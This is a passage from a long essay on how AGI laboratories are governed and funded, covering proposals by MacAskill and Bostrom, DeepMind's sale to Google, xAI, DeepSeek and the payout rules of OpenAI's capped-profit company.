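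The larger training runs are also meant to let the project slow down later. Member countries would forbid very large training runs outside the project unless it approved them, so with a long lead it could pause for months without a competitor overtaking it. AGI would probably arrive sooner under this plan, which MacAskill says he would gladly accept in return for more control. The plan is risky because the members would speed up first and might not be willing to stop later. Stopping a training run is not on his list of major decisions, so the United States could probably order a pause alone. The allies could force one only through the kill switches or a safety policy that had already passed with two-thirds of the votes.

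### Open Global Investment

Bostrom, also a philosopher, would leave AGI to companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He says this is close to what already happens, and Anthropic's listing has since brought the current arrangement closer to his model. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. There could be several competing companies or a single one, which he calls AGI Corp.

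He illustrates how AGI Corp could separate votes from profits with three classes of share. All three carry a claim on profits, but a Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy Class A. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might hold the other two, and the company could give Class C to its founders and other key parties. The numbers of shares below are invented to show the effect:

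| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of profits | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 1 | 90% | 31% |
| B | 99 million | 10 | 9.9% | 34% |
| C | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 35% |

A rival country that bought every Class A share would receive 90 percent of the profits, but the other two classes could still outvote it. Its government could get more influence by accepting the framework, so the United States has something to bargain with. Bostrom also suggests limiting any one country to perhaps 20 percent of the company.

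One objection to ownership through shares is that influence would depend on wealth. Bostrom replies that a project owned by the American government would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the inequality of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own.

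The comparison works better for profits than for control. It assumes that ownership of AGI Corp would be spread roughly like share ownership in general, but founders and early investors hold large parts of today's AI companies. Votes could be even more concentrated than ownership. In the example above, whoever received the Class C shares would have over a third of the votes with a thousandth of the shares.

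One online commenter on Bostrom's paper had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, to avoid contributing to the danger from AI. The commenter found it hard to accept a plan that made the early owners of AGI companies legitimate holders of enormous wealth and influence, believing they had made the world less safe. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules, but that governments could still tax it, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax on gains above $1 trillion. Another reader thought that wealth was a terrifyingly arbitrary way to choose who would hold such power, and that a company this strong could block any later reform. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, but he has no mechanism to make the owners give up their position afterwards.

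Others doubted that foreigners would trust any American promise. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy American assets, and that property law is more dependable than other American commitments. The law gives him some support, because Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, whereas the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes, including foreigners' property. For practical protection, he would also place data centres abroad and give a group of countries keys that, used together, could shut down those in the United States.

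A listed company must publish its accounts and disclose its main risks, but it can keep its research secret, including its code and models. Bostrom worries that even the required disclosures could help competitors. He suggests that regulators could grant exemptions from them, or that a listed fund could own a large part of an AGI company that stayed private. Investors would then know less about what they owned, including how safe it was.

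Bostrom argues that under his model either the company or the government could stop a dangerous system, while in a government project only the government could. If several companies were competing, though, one that stopped would risk losing to the others. A single company with a long lead would have more freedom to wait. But the government may be less likely to stop a dangerous system than Bostrom suggests. He wants politically powerful people to own shares so that they will resist any attempt to seize the company, and those same people would lose money if the government halted the company's research for safety reasons.

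Bostrom remarked that every model of governance shares the problem of an AI trying to take over. A member of MIRI's technical governance team objected in a comment that an international agreement to halt development would deal with this problem directly by preventing anyone from building such an AI. Bostrom accepted that his model would presumably be wrong for people who want to stop AGI completely, but he thought developers were more likely to succeed in aligning AI with human goals than governments were to shut it down.

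## Laboratories owned by a larger company

When a large company buys a laboratory, it pays for the researchers and computers, so the laboratory no longer has to bargain with many investors, donors or consortium members. In return, the company gets the results, chooses the directors and has the final say on what the laboratory builds and who may use it. Founders who worry about giving up this control can ask for promises before they sell, as the founders of the London company DeepMind did when they sold it to Google in 2014.

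### DeepMind's investors and their motives

Demis Hassabis, a games designer turned neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, who had once worked at Webmind. Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article, that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference. He wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the event. Thiel went on to invest £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

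Thiel had said in 2009 that his biggest fear about the singularity was that it would take too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested for nearly the opposite reason. He feared advanced AI and wanted some influence over how the company handled the danger. Elon Musk also bought shares, and said in 2014 that he was less interested in a return than in keeping an eye on the technology.

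The sale to Google paid all of these investors for their shares and ended whatever influence the worried ones had bought. According to Hodson, Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000 percent, or 51 times their money, although DeepMind had not built AGI and had hardly sold anything. That return would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £71 million in little more than three years. For an investor who wanted to triple their money on average, a 1 in 17 chance of such a return would have been enough to justify the bet.

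### What Google bought and what it promised

*Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put the price Google paid for DeepMind at more than $500 million, while Hodson put it at $600 million. Hodson writes that Hassabis didn't need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power than games were likely to provide.

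In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff. It billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, £54 million for its services but still lost £282 million. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. For 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million on revenue of £826 million, but nearly all the revenue came from Alphabet, so the profit depended on what the owner chose to pay.

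Google accepted two important conditions when it bought DeepMind. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a former DeepMind researcher, reports Hassabis as saying that under the acquisition agreement no DeepMind technology would "be used for military or intelligence purposes". The second condition was an ethics board, and a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, describes Suleyman as the founder who pressed Google hardest for it.

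Hodson's sources described a contract behind the board, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers drew up and the two companies signed before the sale. It gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. One source said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous work. Another said all three founders sat on the board.

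Outsiders could not check any of this. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on the board or whether it had officially met. According to later press accounts, the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with Musk present. Within months he helped found OpenAI as a competitor. It is hard to fill such a board with outsiders because people who understand AGI well enough to oversee a laboratory often have plans of their own.

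### Who could enforce the conditions

A contract helps only if someone can and will sue to enforce it. Hodson names Google and DeepMind as the parties to the review agreement. DeepMind would have needed its directors' consent to sue Google, and Google could replace those directors once it owned all of DeepMind's shares. The two companies could also amend the agreement without anyone else's consent.

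The founders may have had rights under the sale contract, but to enforce them they would have had to sue their employer while it still owed them money. Hodson reports that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale, and estimates that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million. Tallinn had sold his shares, and DeepMind's staff and the public had not signed the contract. A state attorney general can act against a charity that breaks its promises, but no official was responsible for enforcing this bargain.

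The agreement was also weak because it covered only "AGI technology." It would not apply until somebody decided that a technology counted as AGI, and Google could earn a great deal from earlier systems.

In practice the founders' strongest leverage was the threat to leave. Many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google did not want them to end up at Facebook or Apple. The threat protected the core research better than the rest of the company. In 2016 DeepMind set up a health division, whose software was meant to warn hospital doctors when a patient got worse. Suleyman promised that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts or products, and appointed an independent panel to review the division's work. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in 2017. According to Hodson's sources, he thought the panel was for show, and Suleyman had scoffed at his request for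 the powers of a non-executive director. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, thought it was stronger than that because its members could speak in public. Google took over the health division anyway in November 2018, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind replied to critics that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

### The search for a more independent form

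DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a structure that would not depend on its goodwill. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the talks. The options included spinning off part of the company and adopting a legal form that nonprofits use. In Britain that is often a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can buy it. The founders believed that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google replied that independence made no sense given how much it had invested in DeepMind.

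Google ended the talks with DeepMind in April 2021. The founders had wanted a body that could overrule Google, but an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

In April 2023 DeepMind lost much of its remaining independence when Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google needed a competitor quickly. Hassabis, who described the period to Mallaby as "wartime," became head of the combined laboratory. This gave him more influence inside Google, but he now had to supply the models for its products.

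### How the military promise ended

In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, and Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for some surveillance. That year 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew it.

In February 2025 Google removed the ban from its principles. "Our values and our intent has not changed," Hassabis said, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him whether he had compromised on the 2014 contract to have a chance of building AGI. Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that anyone could now download capable models. Both points may be good reasons to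 work with armies, but they are reasons to change a promise that the sellers had asked for precisely because Google's circumstances might change.

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but does not let Google "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, so Google has little power to enforce these limits.

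About 600 employees had warned the company against the deal. DeepMind's British staff then voted by 98 percent to unionise, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026). One of their demands is an independent ethics body, similar to what the founders thought they had secured in 2014.

Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. Turner also hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to resign, but guesses that Dean did not. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted guarantees that did not rely on trust, but later decided it was more useful to build trust and be involved in decisions. Turner thinks the Pentagon deal shows how little that involvement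 achieves, although he grants Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

Other laboratories faced the same pressure that year. Anthropic, which has no parent company, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI made a deal. An independent laboratory can therefore refuse such demands, but it may choose not to. DeepMind's leaders could argue or resign, but Google made the decision.

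### Vicarious

Vicarious, a San Francisco company that also began in 2010, was in a much weaker position when it sold itself. Dileep George founded it with Scott Phoenix and took the same brain-based approach there that he now takes as leader of Astera's AGI team. Thiel's venture fund, Moskovitz, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos backed it. It registered as a flexible purpose corporation, a Californian form similar to a PBC.

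After some years of research, the company turned to robots for warehouses and factories. In April 2022 Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, bought it for a reported $100 million, about 40 percent of the roughly $250 million investors had put in. George and a few other researchers joined DeepMind, while the robotics business went to Intrinsic.

Neither side announced any conditions like DeepMind's. Vicarious could hardly have insisted on them, whereas DeepMind had at least two giant companies bidding for it. A laboratory that is short of time and investors has to take the offer it gets. Its special legal form doesn't help, because writing a purpose into the charter doesn't provide money for salaries. Alphabet kept what it had bought even though George could later leave for Astera.

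### xAI

xAI, Musk's AI company, changed its form three times in three years. It began in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form much like Delaware's PBC. Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report on its effect on the public, as The Decoder noted. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024, citing state records. xAI had made no announcement, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. Shareholders can vote a company out of benefit status, so the form binds a controlling owner only for as long as that owner likes it.

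In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social media company. SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026, valuing it at $250 billion. Musk ran all three companies, so he dominated both sides of each deal. Google, by contrast, had to persuade DeepMind's founders to sell.

The new parent could raise sums that few AI laboratories could match. In June 2026 SpaceX raised $75 billion in its stock market listing, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). It needed the money, since it had a net loss of $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of the year, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The filing also showed that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year, which is about 80 percent of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. A parent that owns its laboratory's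 computers can choose to rent them to a competitor that will make better use of them or pay more.

The listing left Musk in control. Fortune (2026) explained that the public's Class A shares carry one vote each and Musk's Class B shares carry ten. If Class B makes up a fraction b of all the shares, it has

10b / (10b + (1 − b))

of the votes, which passes one half when b is more than 1/11. Someone who held all the Class B shares could therefore outvote everyone else with just over 9 percent of the company. Musk had 85.1 percent of the votes before the listing.

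He could choose most of the directors with even less than that 9 percent. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended registration document, says that he elects a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, whatever their share of the company's total votes. Only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. In a separate article, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which overseers of large investment funds complained that he could lose his job only by voting against himself. Shareholders must also take their claims to arbitration, so they cannot bring the public lawsuits that investors usually use to challenge a board.

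People who bought SpaceX shares paid for part of an AGI laboratory but got almost no say over it. Musk can halt a dangerous system without asking anybody, and nobody else in the company can stop him if he decides to go ahead with one.

### DeepSeek

In 2023 Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, China, that lets anyone download its models. He paid for it with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. The fund already owned thousands of Nvidia chips, which it used to find patterns in share prices. Company records showed that Liang controlled DeepSeek through his own stake and several partnerships, so High-Flyer was technically its sister company, not its parent.

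Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that venture funds wanted an exit and quick sales, which did not suit basic research. DeepSeek had taken no outside investment when its R1 model became famous in January 2025, so no outside investor had been able to demand a product from it. It had released several models at very low prices.

A hedge fund is an uneven source of money, however. Most of the money it manages belongs to clients, and it can spend only its fees. Suppose a fund manages $8 billion, charges 1 percent a year and keeps a fifth of any gains. It collects $320 million in a year when its investments rise 15 percent, but only $80 million in a flat year. A laboratory that had planned on the larger sum would then have to cut back or find another backer. Selling shares would solve that problem, but it would bring in investors who, as Liang said, want an exit, though a founder who kept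 most of the votes could ignore them for some time.

### Steady money against an independent veto

The case for a rich parent company is strongest in a laboratory's early years. DeepMind could lose hundreds of millions of pounds while its researchers worked on the board game Go and the shapes of proteins. It did not have to persuade new investors every eighteen months that AGI was close, so it had less reason to exaggerate or to release something half-tested. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI gave it some of the same security without full ownership.

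But a parent company has competitors too. Mallaby concludes that the incentives for a gradual release of AI "crumbled" once the public embraced ChatGPT. Google's money didn't shield DeepMind from that change and, if anything, made it worse, because Google had a huge search business to defend. A laboratory without a parent might have chosen not to join that race, if its investors had let it.

Turner argues for binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually for legislation. A seller could secure some of these protections by giving a separate charity the rights to its most important technology. The charity would license those rights to the buyer on conditions, and would have its own directors and the right to sue.

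Such a veto would lower the sale price. Suppose $400 million of a $600 million price reflects the chance that the laboratory will build AGI, and the buyer expects the charity to block its plans in half of those cases. The laboratory is then worth $200 million less to the buyer, and the seller's investors would have to accept a third less for their shares. Some might refuse, but founders are still in a better position to ask for a veto before the sale, when they can refuse to sell their own shares. DeepMind's founders were still asking for a nonprofit structure years after they had sold theirs.

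## OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, the form DeepMind's founders had tried and failed to get from Google. Altman, Musk, Sutskever, the software engineer Greg Brockman and several others launched it in December 2015, largely because they did not want Google to build AGI unopposed. Within three years its leaders decided that donations would never pay for the work. They kept the nonprofit but set up a company under it, whose investors could earn a large profit up to a fixed limit.

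### The billion-dollar pledge

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk emailed that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", proposed announcing $1 billion, and said he would cover whatever others did not give. The nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). TechStory, citing tax filings, reports that donations through 2021 totaled $133.2 million, about 13 percent of the $1 billion pledge.

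Even so, OpenAI was rich by the standards of AGI charities. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a guide to exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit, lists tax returns showing that OpenAI had income of about $33 million and 99 employees in 2017. MIRI took in $5.9 million that year.

Suppliers also sold OpenAI computing at a discount, partly for the publicity. Amazon provided $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to Microsoft slides that GeekWire found in the court records, and in 2016 Altman negotiated a similar deal with Microsoft. But in 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a program to play the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft turned it down. One Microsoft executive wrote that the publicity would help but that he would not "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI then took the project to Google.

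Dota 2 also changed the founders' view of what AGI would cost. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that the same general learning method kept improving as it got more computing power, "seemingly without limit". By 2018 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever estimated that developing AGI would take $10 billion, about 75 times the total that donors gave.

### The argument over control

Musk suggested in 2015 that an ordinary company paired with a nonprofit would probably work better than a charity alone. By the summer of 2017 the others agreed they needed a for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would run it.

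A draft ownership table from that September gave Musk 51.2 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11 percent each. Sutskever suggested three board seats for Musk and one for each of the other three, who together could have blocked him. Musk wanted four seats, a majority. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or more.

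Brockman and Sutskever were willing to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, but they wanted an ironclad agreement that nobody would have absolute control of AGI after the first two or three years. They told Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They rejected his argument that they could always protect themselves by leaving, because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was close to AGI. In the same email, they asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.

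Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". He had already withheld his usual quarterly gift of $5 million. He later proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and left the board in February 2018 after the others refused. They had also considered selling tokens to the public, as SingularityNET had just done, but Musk thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

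OpenAI still sought donations and announced new donors, including McCaleb and Tallinn. It hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million, according to Altman's testimony as reported in The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. At that rate, raising $10 billion would have taken about 200 years.

### The layers of the 2019 company

OpenAI formed a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, in September 2018 and announced it in March 2019. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts. Limited partners have a claim on the profits and can lose only what they put in. OpenAI arranged the layers like this:

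| Layer | What it was | Its part in the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | The original charity, with a board but no owners | Controlled everything below it and had a right to all profits above the caps |
| OpenAI GP LLC | A company that the charity wholly owned | Acted as general partner and managed the partnership |
| OpenAI LP | The capped-profit company | Employed most of the staff and did the research |
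| Limited partners | Investors and employees | Had a capped claim on profits |

OpenAI (2019) said that only a minority of the charity's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any payout to those partners. In March 2019, three of the eight directors worked for the company. The other five included Karnofsky, who had criticized the Singularity Institute.

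The board could put all the revenue back into research or decline to sell a product. It could also merge OpenAI with another project that shared its values, even if the investors then got nothing. The directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit, so investors who lost money this way could not complain that the board had neglected them.

OpenAI's 2018 term sheet, which summarised the proposed deal, opened with a purple box warning investors that they could lose all their money and would be wise to invest "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, called the plan a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". Investors did accept the risk of getting nothing back, but unlike donors they could hope to receive 100 times what they put in.

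The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who also sat on OpenAI's board. Donors to the charity received no stake in the company. In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking of Hoffman, according to GeekWire. OpenAI says it offered Musk equity and he declined. Musk sued, but a jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case in May 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The finding did not settle whether a charity may build up a laboratory with donations and then sell investors a claim on its profits.

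### The payout rule

The cap limits an investor's total return to a multiple of the original investment. In simplified form, an investor who puts in I and holds a share s of everything the company ever pays out, V, receives

min(sV, cI),

where c is the cap and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The rest of the investor's share, if any, goes to the nonprofit. For the first round c was 100.

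Suppose someone invests $10 million for a 1 percent share. The cap is then 100 × $10 million, or $1 billion.

| Total paid out | 1 percent of it | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap starts to bind when sV = cI, or V = cI/s, which is $100 billion here. The investment valued the whole company at I/s, or $1 billion, so the cap binds only once total payouts exceed 100 times that valuation. Dilution raises this threshold. If later share sales cut the investor's stake to 0.5 percent, total payouts must reach $200 billion before the nonprofit receives anything from that stake.

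A cap also limits which investors will take part. A fund that wants to triple its money on average, and expects to lose everything if the company fails, needs at least a 3 percent chance of reaching a cap of 100 times its investment. With a cap of 6 times, it needs a 50 percent chance. OpenAI could therefore lower the cap only as investors became more confident, and it said in 2019 that it expected to do so.

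### Microsoft's money and licences

Microsoft became the largest investor a few months after the launch. It had not joined the first round, and OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes Microsoft's terms from a filing by Musk's lawyers:

| Year | Investment | Cap | Most Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
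| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times at first | $60 billion at first |

These figures add up to $92 billion, exactly the target in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, although Musk's lawyers had good reason to make the terms look generous. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes the memo, and *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) gives the same total.

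In return for the first billion, Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to its technology. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission. In 2021 Microsoft gained the right to sell products based on any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI, and to place up to ten of its employees at OpenAI. The 2023 agreement raised that limit to twenty.

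OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to share revenue in 2021 and settled on an 80–20 split in 2023, with OpenAI reportedly paying Microsoft the 20 percent. A share of revenue is worth more to an investor in a young company than the same share of profit. If OpenAI took in $1 billion and spent $1.5 billion, it would have no profit to distribute but would still owe Microsoft $200 million.

The cap limited only one of the ways Microsoft could make money from OpenAI, because Microsoft could also profit from OpenAI's spending. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, cloud computing sales would bring Microsoft far more than its capped return. Nvidia has a similar interest in Safe Superintelligence, which needs Nvidia's chips.

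### The clause about AGI

None of Microsoft's licences covered AGI. OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would then end, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. At the 2026 trial, one of Musk's lawyers said that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to AGI, but Musk's own side stated in the filing that the agreement excluded AGI.

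The clause was meant to let OpenAI fund AGI by selling its precursors. Microsoft could earn money from each earlier model, while the charity would keep AGI itself and decide how to use it. OpenAI's clause was stronger than DeepMind's review agreement because Microsoft, unlike Google, had no right to appoint the directors who would make the decision.

But the board would have found the power hard to use. Declaring AGI would have ended the commercial deal with Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing, perhaps just when OpenAI needed more computers to run the new system safely. With billions of dollars at stake, Microsoft would also have had reason to dispute the decision. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early if it wanted to escape the contract.

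OpenAI describes AGI as systems that are generally smarter than people and can outperform them at most economically valuable work, but people can disagree for years about what counts as "most". The Information later reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023, under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This test is easier to check, but it measures commercial success, so a dangerous system that nobody had yet sold might fail it.

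### How much would have reached the public

Supporters of the design could point to how much more money it raised. The charity collected about $133 million in six years, while the company got commitments of $13 billion from Microsoft alone in less than four. The company used the first Microsoft supercomputer to train GPT-3, a language model that needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI's first such model, released two years earlier. Fortune (2025) notes that Microsoft and other backers would not have donated such sums. Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, reported in 2017 that Karnofsky had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but nothing suggests that he could have offered billions.

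Critics doubted that the public would receive the extreme gains, and the size of the cap worried some people from the start. TechCrunch pointed out in 2019 that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. Hood wrote that year that Microsoft's cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

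The multiples fell, as OpenAI had promised. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", which matches Microsoft's terms that year. But the company's value also rose, and in March 2023 Musk put it at $30 billion. At that value, a 6x cap takes effect when payouts reach $180 billion. That is higher than the $100 billion in the earlier example, even though the multiple is much lower.

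The total that OpenAI could owe before the nonprofit received the excess also grew with every investment. Musk's lawyers put it at $261 billion under the 2023 agreement. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put it at $275 billion, including $6.08 billion for the nonprofit itself. That $6.08 billion was 100 times OpenAI's $60.8 million valuation of the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed. Donors had given the nonprofit more than twice that valuation.

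Until investors had received their money, the nonprofit would get only about 2 percent of the profits, and Microsoft 49 percent. On Schizer's figures, the nonprofit's part would have depended on total payouts as follows:

| Total paid out | Investors and staff | Nonprofit | Nonprofit's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $98 billion | $2 billion | 2% |
| $275 billion | $269 billion | $6 billion | 2% |
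| $500 billion | $269 billion | $231 billion | 46% |
| $1 trillion | $269 billion | $731 billion | 73% |

The charity that founded OpenAI would get almost nothing if OpenAI became merely a very successful company, but nearly everything if it transformed the economy. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes an estimate by the journalist Garrison Lovely, based on the work of the economist Anton Korinek, that AGI could make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would then get less than 1 percent. The financial columnist Matt Levine, quoted on Willison's blog, imagined the board sending the investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running OpenAI for humanity.

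Hood's objection is therefore weaker now in one respect. By mid-2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, about three times the sum of the 2023 caps. That figure reflects what investors will pay for uncapped shares, not money the company has paid out, but it puts the sums at which the caps would have mattered well within reach.

The more serious weakness was that the cap would grow, a change OpenAI did not announce. *The Economist* and The Information reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, and the Microsoft memo disclosed at the trial confirmed this for Microsoft, whose target would also rise with inflation. At 20 percent a year, Microsoft's $92 billion target would double in less than four years and reach about $570 billion after ten, if Microsoft received nothing in the meantime.

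If every investor's cap rose in the same way, five increases would lift the $269 billion in the table to about $669 billion. The nonprofit would then receive $331 billion of $1 trillion in payouts, instead of $731 billion. After ten increases, investors could claim almost $1.7 trillion, and the nonprofit would receive only its 2 percent. A yearly increase compensates investors for waiting, as interest does, but the longer AGI took, the less likely the cap was to limit their returns.

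The public could not have known this from OpenAI's announcements. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft asked OpenAI to leave the cap of 20 out of its 2019 announcement. The two companies did not disclose the 2021 investment until 2023. The people meant to benefit from the cap could not check whether the board was negotiating well for them.

### What the cap did to incentives

A cap can also make investors more cautious. Suppose the board must choose between a safe plan that will pay out $100 billion and a reckless one with a 1 in 5 chance of paying out $1 trillion and a 4 in 5 chance of paying nothing. Without a cap, the investor with $10 million and a 1 percent share would get $1 billion from the safe plan and an average of $2 billion from the reckless one. With the cap, the safe plan would still pay the investor $1 billion, but the reckless one would pay only $200 million on average,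 so the investor would prefer the safe plan.

A profit cap discourages risk-taking only when returns are near the cap. Suppose an investor with a 1% stake must choose between a certain $10 billion for the company and a 1 in 5 chance of $100 billion. The investor gets $100 million from the safe plan and an average of $200 million from the reckless one, and the cap makes no difference. Before 2023, OpenAI was far from paying out enough to reach its caps, so its investors had the same reasons to want fast growth as those in any other start-up.

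Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion in 2019, but the company committed only $1 billion. According to Musk's lawyers, it hoped the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". In March 2019 OpenAI had said it could create the most value by developing new technology, not commercial products. In 2022 Altman told staff that they needed $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Mira Murati, then a vice president, testified that this became the goal people mentioned most inside the company. OpenAI expanded its sales team to meet it. Microsoft got this result without needing votes, because OpenAI could not continue without the next round of money. Musk had used the same power over the charity when he withheld his donations.

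### Microsoft's veto

OpenAI's investors could not appoint directors or vote on how to run the company. In January 2023 OpenAI restructured the companies beneath the nonprofit, and a new one, OpenAI Global LLC, became the capped-profit company. Microsoft held a minority interest in it, and the nonprofit still controlled it through the general partner. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, though he returned within days.

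The limited partners had some control rights. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, reviewed by GeekWire, they had to approve "Major Decisions", which included mergers, payouts to partners and changes to the company's structure. Approval required a majority, weighted by how much money each partner had contributed. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85 percent of the total, so Microsoft could block any of these decisions alone. Its share reached 98 percent at one point.

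Microsoft's veto was weaker than control, because Microsoft could not use it to start a merger or order a product. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had never rejected a request. But the veto covered changes to OpenAI's structure, so the nonprofit could not replace the capped-profit company with another form unless Microsoft agreed to the terms.

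## Turning OpenAI into a public benefit corporation

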